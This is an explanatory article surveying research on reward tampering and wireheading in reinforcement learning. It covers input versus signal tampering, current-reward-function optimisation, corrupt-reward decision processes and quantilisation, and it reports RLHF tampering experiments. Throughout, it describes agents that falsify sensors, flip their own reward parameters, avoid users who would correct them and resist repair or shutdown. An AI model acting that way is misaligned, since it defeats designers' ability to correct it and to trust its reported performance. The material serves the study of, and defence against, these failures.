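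Suppose a trainer presses a reward button each time a robot puts a piece of trash in the bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to this result, such as recognising trash and grasping it. In Turner's account, reward shapes the policy in this way without becoming its goal, and the process need not produce thoughts about the button. If the robot later works out what the button does, Turner expects it to leave the button alone, because pressing it would train the robot to press the button instead of putting trash in the bin.

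Turner also thinks that training can select for agents with high reward without producing agents that care above all about reward. Evolution selected for genetic fitness, but people don't care above all about their genetic fitness. Cohen replies in the interview that evolution is a slow and fairly dumb optimiser, and that better learning algorithms will much more quickly discard policies that miss out on reward.

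Turner's essay does not contradict Ring and Orseau's analysis. Turner concedes that AIXI would seize control of its reward but denies that real agents come close to AIXI. Proofs that a learning algorithm will find the best policy typically require it to try every action, and a robot that did so in the real world would soon destroy itself. People also dispute how many algorithms the objection covers. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on a discussion forum, cites the writer Gwern, who argues that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms.

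Cohen replies more directly that an agent facing unfamiliar tasks has to learn as it goes what counts as success. In a new video game, for instance, it has to watch the score. It can also tamper with any observation it treats as evidence about its goal, whether or not anyone calls that observation "reward". For Cohen, "it wants to win at chess" and "it believes reward comes from winning at chess" describe the same agent. Choosing between these descriptions therefore doesn't settle how strongly training biases an agent towards the task itself, which remains an open question.

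Much of this dispute doesn't matter for falsified readings. If the wiping robot happens to drop a napkin on the spill, a policy-gradient update reinforces the move whether or not the robot has any notion of reward. Turner's essay accepts the general point and says that, to prevent an AI from hitting the reward button while exploring, the designer should keep the button away until the AI can model the effects of pressing it. This advice works for a button but is much harder to follow when the reward comes from a camera image, because anything the robot can move into view may act as a button.

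Everitt and colleagues also leave open what kind of agent would act on an instrumental goal. They write that doing so may take advanced causal reasoning, but that being able to do something often comes before understanding it.

The robot's motive still affects what it does when its circumstances change. A robot that has only learned to drop napkins is harmless in a kitchen without them, whereas one that pursues the score would look for another way to raise it, such as using a dishcloth or tampering with the lens.

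In a later essay on TurnTrout, Turner narrows the claim to agents that would reliably choose reward without the task over the task without reward. Unintended solutions, such as a program that contains memorised answers to its tests, do not count against it. Since 2022, Turner has also come to consider reward-seeking more likely. Turner has dropped the argument that an agent knows nothing about reward early in training, so training cannot reinforce thoughts about it, because language models have already read about reward before their reinforcement learning begins. Turner still predicts that ordinary training will not by itself turn a system into a reward optimiser.

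### An agent with a reset action

An experiment from late October 2026 gave PPO, one of the algorithms Turner's argument covers, access to a ready-made exploit. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer (2026) trained agents in DoorKey-8x8, a small gridworld where the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agents received a reward for reaching the goal and a bonus to help them explore. The bonus works like relief from hunger.

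Each agent has four "needs", numbers between 0 and 1 that start every episode at 0.5. A need falls when the agent sees a new view, picks something up, drops something or changes the state of a door. The total drive V is a weighted sum of the squared needs, and the bonus at each step is the amount by which V falls:

bonus = V before the step − V after the step

Over an episode, the intermediate values cancel, so these differences add up to the starting drive minus the final drive. The total bonus therefore cannot exceed the starting drive, which was about 0.64.

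A search program had chosen the weights and other settings of this bonus by training agents on two tasks where they could not tamper. Metoyer then trained new agents from scratch and gave them an action that sets all four needs to zero. Metoyer classes this as input tampering because the action changes the numbers used in the reward formula but not the formula itself. Taking the action at the start of an episode gives the agent the whole 0.64 at once.

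Adding the reset action lowered the mean learning score (the success rate averaged over all of training) from 0.829 to 0.136, and the number of runs that solved the task from 20 of 20 to 4 of 20. In a separate set of runs, agents that received only the reward for reaching the goal scored 0.286, so a bonus the agents could tamper with appears to have been worse than no bonus.

Ring and Orseau's agents falsify their inputs because it is the best policy for their utility, but that explanation does not fit here. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, an earlier paper on a similar, hand-designed bonus, Metoyer (2026) calculated what different strategies would earn on 200 layouts of the same gridworld. An agent that never reaches the goal can collect at most 0.75, however often it presses. On every layout, an agent could earn at least 1.46 by pressing once or twice and also solving the task. Yet PPO solved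 the task in only 2 of 80 runs with the reset action, against 71 of 80 without it, so it usually failed to find a policy that its reward favoured. In one of the settings, a penalty of 0.1 per press was enough to make PPO solve the task in every run.

In the later experiment, Metoyer's agents pressed the button less often than agents acting at random would, so they don't seem to have been wireheading, that is, pressing it for its own sake and neglecting the task. They did pass the test for wireheading that Metoyer had set in advance. It required a learning score at least 0.05 below that of agents without a bonus and, late in training, more than one press in a typical episode. The agents met both conditions easily, with a median of about 46 to 48 presses per episode. But an episode lasts up to 640 steps if the agent never reaches the goal, and an agent choosing at random among the seven actions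 would press on 14.3% of its steps, or about 91 times in a full episode. In the last tenth of training, Metoyer's agents pressed on only 7.9% of their steps.

A press rate below chance is poor evidence of a fixation on the button, but it does not rule out wireheading. A second press adds almost no bonus until the needs have grown back, so even an agent that cared only about the bonus would have little reason to press often. The agents collected an average bonus of 0.637, almost the maximum, but a random agent would probably have collected nearly as much, because it would soon press the button by chance. The agents' policies were fairly close to random. Entropy, which measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices, was 1.52 at the end of training, compared with 1.95 for a fully random policy and 0.39 for the agents without the reset action.

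The results also fit a simpler explanation, that the reset action deprived the agents of guidance. Three of the four needs in this bonus never return, so after one reset, picking up the key or opening the door earns no bonus for the rest of the episode. The shortest solution in the earlier paper's layouts had a median length of 17 steps, and an agent that acts at random has only about a 7% chance of taking 17 steps without using the reset action. Untrained agents would therefore seldom have received the bonuses from which the other agents learned.

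Missing hints may not fully explain the results, because they would leave an agent performing about as well as one without a bonus, and these agents did worse. That comparison is between different sets of runs, however. Early in training, the press rate also rose above chance, as expected if PPO was at first reinforcing the rewarded action. Metoyer calls the press criterion weak and treats the fall in the learning score as the main evidence.

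## How does falsifying the input differ from tampering with the reward signal?

Metoyer's reset action changed the numbers in the reward formula but not the formula itself. Everitt and colleagues generalize this distinction with two definitions, each starting from an assumption the designer makes.

The designer hopes that the implemented reward function matches the intended one, or will come to match it, under certain conditions, usually that the agent does not change the source code or interfere with any feedback that trains the function. In signal tampering, the agent influences the reward function by violating one of these conditions. In input tampering, the agent instead changes how the readings relate to the task-relevant facts, so that the relationship falls outside its intended range.

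### A board where the agent can flip its own reward

To model signal tampering, Everitt and colleagues add a user to the diamond gridworld, along with two squares that hold the parameters of the reward function:

reward = (diamond parameter) × (diamonds in the goal area) + (rock parameter) × (rocks in the goal area)

The diamond and rock parameters are each +1 or −1, and each flips whenever the agent steps on its square. At the start, the reward function wrongly rewards rocks instead of diamonds. If the agent steps on the user's square, the user sets the parameters to their intended values, +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. The designer requires that the agent not walk around the user or visit the parameter squares.

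An agent that maximises observed reward sets both parameters to +1 and then collects both rocks and diamonds. With the diamond and one rock in the goal area, it receives an observed reward of 2 per step, although the intended reward is 1 − 1 = 0. If it had let the user correct the function and brought in only the diamond, both rewards would have been 1.

### How this compares with fake diamonds

On the board with the parameter squares, the observation correctly shows a rock, but the altered formula gives reward for it. On the board with fake diamonds, the formula is still the designer's, but the false observation makes it reward diamonds that do not exist.

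An engineer can test the formula with a made-up case. One rock in the goal area should score −1, so a score of +1 reveals the flipped parameter. The formula passes the same test on the board with fake diamonds, because it scores every image there as the designer wanted. To test the camera, the engineer has to physically change something in the world and check how the image responds. Everitt and colleagues loosely define the relationship between facts and readings by how a reading would respond if someone had just changed a task-relevant fact. If someone takes the real diamond away and the image still shows one, the relationship has changed.

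The agent loses no information when it flips a reward parameter. When it falsifies its input, the fake diamonds cover part of its view of the board, which it still needs in order to find the rocks and push them.

How long a change lasts depends on who can undo it. In the gridworlds, a flipped parameter stays flipped until the agent returns to the square or visits the user, and fake diamonds follow the agent until it adds a fifth. Elsewhere, a napkin hides a spill until someone lifts it, while an altered line of code survives a restart and distorts the score of every later reading, including genuine ones. An agent may also try to prevent repairs. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that the best policy for a capable reward maximiser includes stopping people from ending its reward tampering or switching it off, and that it would have to wait for a workable plan before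 acting. Cohen and Hutter make a similar argument about an agent that has put a false number in front of its camera, so resistance to repair does not distinguish input tampering from signal tampering.

A reward function can also, in principle, protect against falsified input by using a whole series of readings and giving no reward when they point to a trick. An agent that replaces the reward function removes this protection.

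### Judging the future by today's reward function

In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter propose removing the agent's incentive to rewrite the reward function. They doubt that locking or encrypting the function would stop a sufficiently capable agent.

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the idea with an agent that plays chess through a text interface. A bug lets the agent submit a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. If the agent judges each future step by the function it will have at that step, the command secures the highest possible value, 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). If it judges the future by its current function, the command looks like a mistake, because a later self that values every position equally will win fewer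 games.

The general method is called current-reward-function optimisation, or current-RF optimisation. For an agent that is choosing its first action, the two ways of adding up future reward are

standard agent: R(S₂; θ₂) + R(S₃; θ₃) + …

current-RF agent: R(S₂; θ₁) + R(S₃; θ₁) + …

where θ₁ stands for the parameters of the reward function now, and θ₂ and θ₃ for those at later steps. The first action can change θ₂ and θ₃, which appear in the upper sum. It comes too late to change θ₁, the only set of parameters in the lower sum. Everitt and colleagues trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a self-rewriting program, the Gödel machine.

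Unlike in ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent must be able to query the reward function for the score of a state it has only predicted. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter tried this method on an earlier board, modelled on the puzzle game Baba Is You, where the agent can change which objects earn reward by pushing the word "reward". The board held more rocks than diamonds, and a standard agent quickly learned to move the word and collect rocks. It got a higher observed reward than the current-RF agent, which left the word alone and did much better at collecting diamonds.

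The reward function may still change later, either because the user corrects it or by accident, and the agent's plans then change too. The agent might push rocks into the goal area and later remove them to make room for diamonds. Everitt and colleagues call this time-inconsistency (TI) and describe two ways for an agent to handle it.

A TI-considering agent takes into account that its later actions will serve whichever reward function is in force at the time. On the board with the parameter squares, its initial function rewards rocks. If it met the user, it would later collect diamonds instead, which would be a loss under its current function. It therefore avoids both the user and the parameter squares and gathers rocks. The agent never alters its reward function, but avoiding the user to preserve that function breaks one of the designer's conditions and so counts as tampering.

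A TI-ignoring agent plans as if its current reward function would guide all its later actions, so meeting the user appears to make no difference. The user's square lies on the direct route to the rocks, and the agent crosses it, receives the corrected reward function and then gathers diamonds as intended. The designer can correct this agent because its plans rest on a false assumption about its own future behaviour.

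These results assume that the reward function is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. They also assume that it is state-based, so that a score depends on the state of the world and not on which function is in force at the time. For the TI-considering agent, the function must also carry no information about how the world will change. Each of these assumptions can fail in practice. If other agents can read the reward function, an agent might rewrite the function to convince them that it will cooperate. A TI-considering agent might rewrite the function to see how the user reacts, if the reaction would give it useful information.

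A designer who mostly fears accidental changes to the reward function might prefer the TI-considering agent, which protects that function. One who fears having written the wrong function should prefer the TI-ignoring agent. Everitt, Filan and colleagues list drawbacks of both. An agent that plans around later changes to itself resists correction, and it may switch off its own exploration, since trying unpromising actions lowers the reward it expects. An agent that ignores such changes is indifferent to them, so it may damage its own program or hardware by accident. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that Q-learning, a common learning algorithm, naturally ignores these changes, while some variants of SARSA, a similar algorithm, take them into account.

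### Why today's function still pays for a fake diamond

Current-RF optimisation does not help on the board with fake diamonds. Suppose that an agent there, at its first step, could also rewrite its reward formula. It scores each future it predicts with its current formula, which counts the diamonds that the observation shows in the goal area. If it works honestly, the formula returns 1 for each step with the real diamond in view. If it rewrites the formula to return 10 per diamond, the current formula still returns 1 per step, so the rewriting gains nothing. If it puts four fakes on its lens, the current formula counts four diamonds and returns 4 per step, so the agent chooses the fakes if the episode is long enough.

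The notation shows what the method leaves out. When the reward function works from an observation, each term in the current-RF sum has the form

R(O(S₂; sensor parameters at step 2); θ₁).

The method fixes θ₁ but not the sensor parameters, which the agent's first action can still change. A designer might try to fix those too, so that the agent evaluates tomorrow's board by what today's untouched camera would show of it. The agent would then have to predict the board itself, not just the images it will receive.

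Everitt, Filan and colleagues acknowledge this gap, noting that their theorem rules out the chess agent changing its utility function but not changing the chessboard program so that it reports wins. Abram Demski's essay *Stable Pointers to Value II* describes the same problem in a system that has learned from examples to recognise bridge-building. Even if the system judges its plans by its current classifier, it has a reason to play a video of bridge-building in front of its camera. The designer can add training examples with a television in front of the lens, but cannot anticipate every such trick.

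*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) turned the principle into a method for standard deep reinforcement learning. Whenever the agent has an experience with a surprising reward, the program trains two copies of the agent, one with that experience and one without it, for 5,000 updates each in the gridworlds. It then scores the two resulting policies with the agent's current estimate of reward, and the agent learns from the experience only if the policy trained with it scores at least as high as the other. The agent first trains in a safe version of each gridworld, where the exploit is missing, so that its estimate may reflect the real task.

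One of their gridworlds has rocks, diamonds and a switch that raises the observed reward for a rock from −1 to +10. With the method, the agent kept pursuing diamonds and performed about as well as an agent trained on the true reward. In another, the agent waters tomatoes, and stepping into a bucket makes every square look like a watered tomato. The method worked there only after the researchers supplied a model of the environment that tracks the true state of the tomatoes. They could not easily supply such a model for a robot in a real kitchen.

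In a simpler comparison in the same paper, Opryshko and colleagues trained a reward model in the safe version, froze it, and let the policy continue learning from the frozen model's scores. This protected against the switch, because a frozen model never learns that rocks give a reward of 10. With the bucket, observed reward rose well above what watering the tomatoes could earn, while true performance fell. Freezing the reward model therefore protected against a change to the reward but not against a false view of the tomatoes.

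The simulated robot experiments do not contradict this. In one experiment, a four-legged robot receives a large bonus when hard landings disturb its motion sensor. Training with the frozen model worked about as well as training on the true reward, apart from one bad run in ten. The simulated fault only adds to the reward, and the false reading never reaches the frozen model, which uses the simulator's own record of the robot's movements.

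### Learning what the designer intended

Everitt and colleagues also consider agents that expect their reward function to improve and do not resist the change. In direct learning, the agent treats the intended reward function as fixed but unknown, and the user's feedback as evidence about it. The agent cannot alter what the user intended, so its only reason to influence the feedback is to make it more informative. On the board with the parameter squares, it goes to the user as soon as possible, provided it knows the user's correction is trustworthy.

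That proviso is hard to meet because the agent never observes the intended reward. It therefore cannot learn from experience how feedback relates to that reward, and the designer has to specify the relationship. A natural choice is to assume that the user acts more or less rationally towards the goal, but feedback that the agent has corrupted may not fit this assumption. If the specification is wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative. The agent can also go too far in seeking information, for example by interrogating the user by force.

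An agent with a counterfactual reward function optimizes the reward function that would have resulted if it had followed a fixed, harmless policy. Suppose the harmless policy is to walk to the user and stay there. If the agent predicts that the user would then have set the function to reward diamonds, it gathers diamonds, whatever the parameter squares now hold. This method requires a harmless policy and a good causal model of how the user updates the function, but the designer does not have to specify how feedback relates to intentions. The agent may ignore a real correction that the user would not have made under the harmless policy.

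In their basic form, both designs apply the reward function to the true state of the world. They specify which reward function the agent should optimize, but they don't help an agent that sees only images determine whether the diamond in the image is real.

### Cases near the boundary

A picture held in front of a camera is clearly input tampering, since the image no longer depends on the spill it is meant to show. A persuaded rater is harder to classify, because the rater is the implemented reward function and also looks at evidence. To tell which was tampered with, one can show the rater accurate and complete evidence and ask for a new score. If the new score is right, the agent had falsified the input. If the rater still gives the wrong score because the agent has threatened them or changed what they value, the agent has changed the reward function. An agent that changes the rater's mind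 with a sound argument might be doing neither, depending on whether the designer wanted raters to be open to argument.

Suppose the wiping robot spreads a spill into a film so thin that the perception program marks none of its pixels. Whether this counts as input tampering depends on whether the designer regarded thin films as part of the normal range. It looks like a misreading because nothing covers the camera and the image is accurate, but spreading the liquid also changed how the amount of spill relates to the number of marked pixels.

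Everitt's use of these terms has changed. In a comment on *Defining AI wireheading*, an essay by Stuart Armstrong, Everitt separates gaming, which exploits a flaw in the process that computes the reward, from tampering, which modifies that process. The later paper by Everitt and colleagues treats input tampering as a type of gaming, in which the agent exploits the reward function by tampering with its input. Under both versions, gaming can also occur without any tampering. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, for example, an agent drove in circles to hit the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the course. Opryshko and colleagues expect their method to fail in that case, because a reward model trained on the game's score would already value the targets.

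In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a language model helps create its own reward function, because people compare pairs of its responses and a reward model learns from their choices. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, deliberately trained a language model to give either good answers that mentioned "AI" or poor answers that did not when a prompt contained the words "can you". Another language model then ranked the answers by helpfulness and harmlessness. In 41.21% of the resulting pairs, the preferred answer mentioned "AI" and the rejected one did not, while the reverse occurred in only 0.12%. With human raters, the figures were 36.05% and 1.31%.

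The reward model trained on these comparisons learned to favor the keyword. When Hahm and colleagues gave it pairs of answers with similar content, it scored the one that mentioned "AI" higher in 76.9% of cases. Reinforcement learning then raised the share of responses containing the keyword from 19.4% to 100%.

None of the usual labels fits this case well. The raters saw the real answers and correctly preferred the better ones, so nobody falsified the input. The policy influenced its reward function through the training data, but collecting comparisons of a model's own answers is normal procedure, so it is not obvious that any of the designer's conditions failed. Hahm and colleagues distinguish their case from reward tampering because the manipulation serves to reinforce an unwanted behaviour, not to maximise reward. They built that behaviour in and leave open whether it arises in ordinary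 training.

Two of their follow-up experiments help locate the cause. In the first, they took other models that had no link between quality and the keyword, and trained them with reward models built from the tainted comparisons. The keyword rate rose from 10.0% to 21.4% in one model and from 11.0% to 15.0% in the other, so the policy's influence on the reward function has an effect of its own. In the second, four independent reward models picked the best of several answers from the original policy. The keyword spread even though all four preferred answers without it, because they were choosing the better answers, which contained the keyword more often. Breaking the link between quality and the keyword prevented that part of the effect, which a tamper-proof reward function would not have done.

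### Is the difference in the world or in the designer's intentions?

Whether changing a file or moving a napkin counts as tampering depends at least partly on interpretation, although whether the agent did it is a fact about the world. Everitt and colleagues point out that nobody can identify signal tampering from a Markov decision process alone. The parameter squares on their board are ordinary squares until someone interprets them as a reward function and says which visits are improper. If the board were interpreted as a puzzle about flipping switches, the same moves would solve it.

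Armstrong reaches a similar conclusion from the older word "wireheading", which the essay defines as manipulating a narrow measurement channel that someone meant to track a goal, instead of moving towards the goal. In Armstrong's example, an AI with the task of raising air pressure builds a small pressurised dome around every barometer. This is clearly wireheading, but it clearly no longer is if the domes grow and merge until one covers the planet. The definition doesn't give a clear boundary between the two cases.

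The line between the input and the function also depends on how the designer divides the software. The wiping robot has a perception program that marks spill pixels and a few lines of code that subtract the counts. If the designer treats the marked pixels as the input, an agent that alters the perception program is falsifying the input. If a single learned model turns raw images into a score, an agent that makes the same change to that model is tampering with the reward signal.

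This choice matters because a current-RF agent judges the future by today's reward function, so it has no reason to alter any part of that function. A designer who counts the perception program as part of the reward function therefore gets more protection than one who counts only the subtraction. The protection can extend as far as the camera's raw output, but it cannot cover the table, because the scene is always outside the program that scores it.

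Some researchers ignore the distinction and describe all corruption at once. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, write

observed reward = d(inner reward),

where the inner reward is what a judge who knows the true state would give, and d is a delusion function that depends on that state. If a napkin turns a reward of 0 into 400, then d(0) = 400, and the same holds if the robot overwrites the number in memory. Corrupt reward decision processes also merge the two. For an agent that sees only the final number, or a theorist who wants to bound the harm that false rewards can do, the cause of the error makes no difference.

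The merged description can also support a remedy. Everitt and Hutter allow their agent to take an action only if two predictions about the result agree: how likely each reward is, and how likely it would be given the agent's beliefs about the true goal. If a chess agent rigs its sensor to report a win, it can be sure of receiving a 1, but its beliefs about chess make a win much less certain, so the rule forbids the rigging. The designer does not have to list the forbidden tricks, but it is still an open problem how to give the agent two sets of beliefs that agree whenever it has not rigged anything.

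The rule also requires the agent to know, independently of the reward, which state its action leads to. That is reasonable if the robot overwrites a number and can still see the table. If it covers its only camera, it loses track of the state as well as the reward, and a single delusion function no longer describes the whole failure. The merged form is also too coarse for choosing between defences. A commenter on Armstrong's essay asked why distinguish wireheading from other reward hacking, and the reply was that the remedies may differ. They did for Opryshko and colleagues, whose frozen reward model worked against the switch but not against the bucket.

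## Can an agent learn the true reward from readings that may be false?

In their corrupt reward Markov decision process, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues treat all false rewards alike, whatever caused them. They use this model to work out when an agent can still learn to earn true reward.

### A decision process with two rewards

The model starts from an ordinary Markov decision process with a finite number of states. Every state s has a true reward between 0 and 1, and a corruption function C turns it into the reward the agent sees:

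observed reward in s = Cₛ(true reward in s)

Cₛ returns the true reward unchanged in a state without corruption, but always returns 1 in the shower that short-circuits the house robot's reward sensor.

A corrupt state gives the same false reward reading on every visit, which makes corruption harder to deal with than random error. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) studies a learner whose reward readings are false only some of the time. After enough visits, most of the readings for each state and action are genuine, so the learner can recover the true reward by taking the median. The median doesn't help in the shower, because every reading there is the same false 1.

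At the start, the agent knows only a class of worlds, one of which it is in. Regret here counts only true reward:

regret after t steps = (most true reward any policy could expect in this world) − (true reward the agent can expect)

The worst-case regret is the largest regret across all the worlds in the class.

### The mirror argument

If every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, no agent can be sure of doing well. The proof pairs each world with another that looks the same to the agent but has the opposite true rewards.

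Suppose the house robot reads a reward of 0.6 for baking cakes and 1 for standing in the shower. In one possible world, the true rewards are 0.6 for baking and 0 for the shower. In another, they are 0.4 for baking and 1 for the shower. The robot should bake in the first world and stand in the shower in the second, but its readings are the same in both.

The mirror of any world has true reward 1 − r wherever the original has r, and its corruption function is Cₛ(1 − x) instead of Cₛ(x). The observed reward in the mirror world is Cₛ(1 − (1 − r)) = Cₛ(r), the same as in the original. Since the agent sees the same readings, it behaves the same way in both worlds. At each step it earns a true reward of r in one world and 1 − r in the other, so over t steps its total true rewards in the two worlds add up to t.

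Let G be the agent's true total in the first world, and let M and m be the most and the least that any policy could earn there. In the mirror world the agent earns t − G, and the best policy earns t − m. Therefore

regret in the first world = M − G

regret in the mirror world = (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m

The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one of them is (M − m)/2 or more. M − m is also the regret of the worst possible policy in the first world. If we choose the world where this difference is largest, we get the theorem that every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent. A robot that could only bake or shower would reach this lower bound by tossing a coin, without looking at its rewards.

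Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues don't find the result surprising, because a class that allows every kind of corruption leaves no connection between observed and true reward. One might reply that an agent should prefer simple explanations, and that a world with accurate readings is a simpler explanation than one with reversed readings. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines this reply for a related problem, in which an agent tries to infer what a person wants from what they do.

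Armstrong and Mindermann describe the person as a reward function R together with a planner, the procedure that turns R into behaviour. Someone who competently pursues R behaves exactly like someone who wants the opposite, −R, and whose planner always gets things backwards. The second description adds only two minus signs, so a computer program for it is hardly any longer. Some absurd descriptions are even shorter, such as one in which the person wants nothing and just happens to act this way. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the agent needs assumptions about people's goals or rationality that it cannot get from observation. Their claims about length are only partly formal, because they depend on what counts as a reasonable programming language. The robot's mirror world also adds little to the length of a description, since it takes only two subtractions from 1.

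### Why treating reward as evidence is not enough

The theorem no longer applies if the designer can limit the corruption. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues assume that some states are safe and that at most q of the remaining, risky states are corrupt. To make the task easier, they also let the agent reach any state from any other and stay in any state, and they assume that high rewards are common. At least half of the risky states have a true reward of 0.5 or more, at least 90% have 0.1 or more, and so on for every other level.

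A natural design for this setting is an agent that has no interest in observed reward for its own sake. It holds beliefs about which world it is in, updates them with each reading, and follows the policy with the highest expected true reward. If it believed the shower reading was false, it would stay out of the shower. Yet once two or more states can be corrupt, there are classes of worlds in which this agent does as badly in the worst case as one that simply maximises observed reward. For both, the long-run regret per step is

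1 − 1/(number of risky states).

Suppose there are ten risky states, with readings of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. After exploring them all, the agent settles on one, perhaps the state that reads 0.9 because a perfect score looks suspicious. The readings would be the same in a world where that state is truly worth 0.1 and the state that reads 0.1 is truly worth 1, so the agent would make the same choice there and earn 0.1 per step when it could have earned 1. Only two states are corrupt in that world, and high rewards are still common. A world like this exists for any state the agent might choose.

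This is a worst case, and an agent with good prior beliefs may do much better in the environments it is likely to encounter. For example, an engineer who knows that water damages sensors could build that knowledge into the robot, but the robot cannot learn it from the readings. If the engineer knew exactly how observed reward relates to true reward, they could write a reward function that corrects for the difference.

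### Judging a state from somewhere else

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the robot learns what the shower is worth only while standing in it, so no other reading can contradict the false one. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues therefore consider decoupled feedback, where an agent in state s receives a reading about a randomly chosen state, which may not be s. The corruption depends on where the agent is when it gets the reading, not on which state the reading is about. For instance, while in the kitchen, the robot could ask someone whether it should stand in the shower, and the water could not affect the answer.

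For example, a world might have two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and an agent that knows at most one state is corrupt.

| Feedback | Readings in state 1 | Readings in state 2 | True rewards still possible (state 1, state 2) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | State 1 is worth 0 | State 2 is worth 1 | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |
| Decoupled | State 1 is worth 0, state 2 is worth 1 | State 1 is worth 0, state 2 is worth 1 | (0, 1) |

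With ordinary feedback, either reading could be false, so the agent can rule out only (1, 0), which would require both to be false. With decoupled feedback, the agent receives the same two values in both states. Any true rewards other than (0, 1) would mean both states are corrupt, which the agent knows is impossible.

The general theorem requires that the agent can get readings of each state's reward from at least one safe state or from more than 2q states, where q is the maximum number of corrupt states. A reading from a safe state is always right. Among readings from 2q + 1 states, at most q can be wrong, so at least q + 1, a majority, give the true value. If three states may be corrupt, readings from seven states are enough. Under this condition, the agent can learn the true reward function in finite expected time. The agent that treats reward as evidence, which failed badly with ordinary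 feedback, then has an average regret that shrinks to zero. With ordinary feedback, the agent can get a reading of a state's reward only from that state, so the condition holds only if no state is corrupt.

"Finite" can still be very long. The proof has the agent wander at random until it has heard about every state from every other, and bounds the expected time by

4D × |A|^(2D) × |S|³,

where |A| is the number of actions, |S| the number of states and D the expected length of the longest trip between two states. On a board of five by five squares with five actions, D is 8 and the bound is about 8 × 10¹⁶ steps. An agent that planned its route would need far fewer. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, later turned decoupling into a practical training method, which asks for feedback on an action drawn independently of the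 one the agent takes.

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues think two sources of feedback can realistically meet the condition. Stories can describe almost any state and reach the agent almost anywhere, and a supervisor can carefully evaluate situations while the agent is back in a safe laboratory.

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is less certain to meet it. In CIRL, the agent infers the true reward by watching a person who knows it. Some researchers argued that such an agent is immune to corruption because it uses its observations only as evidence. Others replied that it is as exposed as any other agent, since the person's actions are another signal that depends on the reward.

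Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues constructed a case where a CIRL agent goes wrong. The agent can move to either of two states or let the person's action influence what happens. Whenever it lets the person influence the outcome in state 2, it sees them try to stay, but half the time they end up in state 1. The person may want to stay and often fail. Or state 2 may be corrupt, and the agent may be misperceiving a person who is trying to leave and succeeds half the time. Both explanations predict the same observations. An agent that considers corruption less likely will stay in state 2 for good, and if the person wanted to leave, its regret is as high as possible.

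The agent cannot check this from state 1, because the person's actions there do not affect whether they move to state 2 and so give no evidence of which state they prefer. This problem requires a more contrived setup than the shower example, so CIRL agents may be less vulnerable than ordinary ones. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) extends CIRL to settings where the players see only part of the state. It also considers the reverse harm, in which the agent's action gives the person a less informative view than another action would have.

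### When the judges share a fault

The majority vote still gives the true reward when all q corrupt states give the same false value, so their errors need not be independent. Correlated corruption is still dangerous because a single fault can corrupt more than q states at once.

Suppose the robot hears about the shower in seven rooms and believes the majority, and each room has a 10% chance of garbling what it hears. If the rooms fail independently, four or more garble the message only about 0.3% of the time. If the robot hears everything through one microphone that has a 10% chance of being faulty, the majority is wrong 10% of the time. All seven readings may even agree when they are wrong, so agreement doesn't show that they are right. According to Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, if there is no limit on corruption, an agent cannot distinguish a world where no state is corrupt from one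 where every state is corrupt in a consistent way. A designer who relies on several cameras has to check whether they share a part that could make them all wrong together.

The supervisor's judgement may also be wrong. A supervisor who wrongly believes that showers are good for robots will give the same wrong answer in every room, including the laboratory. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues limit their theorem to sensory corruption for this reason, and suggest that different assumptions are needed for irrational or mistaken supervisors.

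### Choosing at random among good options

An agent without a second source of judgements can still reduce its risk by not always choosing the action with the highest reading. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed this idea, called quantilisation. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, a quantiliser starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those a person would be likely to take. It ranks them by expected utility and picks at random from the top share, say the top 10%. No action can then be more than ten times as likely as in the base distribution, so the expected hidden harm is at most ten times what it would be under that distribution.

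Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues apply this to states. Their agent visits every state, lists those with an observed reward of at least δ, picks one of them at random and stays there. Under their assumption that high rewards are common, at least (1 − δ)|S| states pass the threshold. At most q of these are corrupt, and in the worst case those are worth nothing, while the others are worth at least δ. The agent can therefore expect a true reward per step of at least

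δ × (1 − q/((1 − δ)|S|)).

A higher threshold raises the first factor but leaves fewer states to choose from, so it lowers the second. The best compromise is δ = 1 − √(q/|S|), which gives

long-run regret per step ≤ 1 − (1 − √(q/|S|))².

If one state in a set of 1,000 is corrupt, the bound is about 0.06. The threshold is about 0.968 and at least 32 states pass it, so the agent has roughly a 3% chance of picking the corrupt one. It may lose another 3% because the state it picks need not have the maximum reward. The bound rises to 0.19 when 1% of states are corrupt and to 0.53 when 10% are.

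Random choice helps here because the corrupt states tend to be the ones a maximiser would choose. If they were scattered at random, random choice would make no difference. The agent also has to randomise over states rather than actions. Suppose one action leads to a good state and 99 others lead to the same corrupt state. An agent that picks actions at random will nearly always end up in the corrupt state, whereas one that picks at random between the two states will avoid it half the time.

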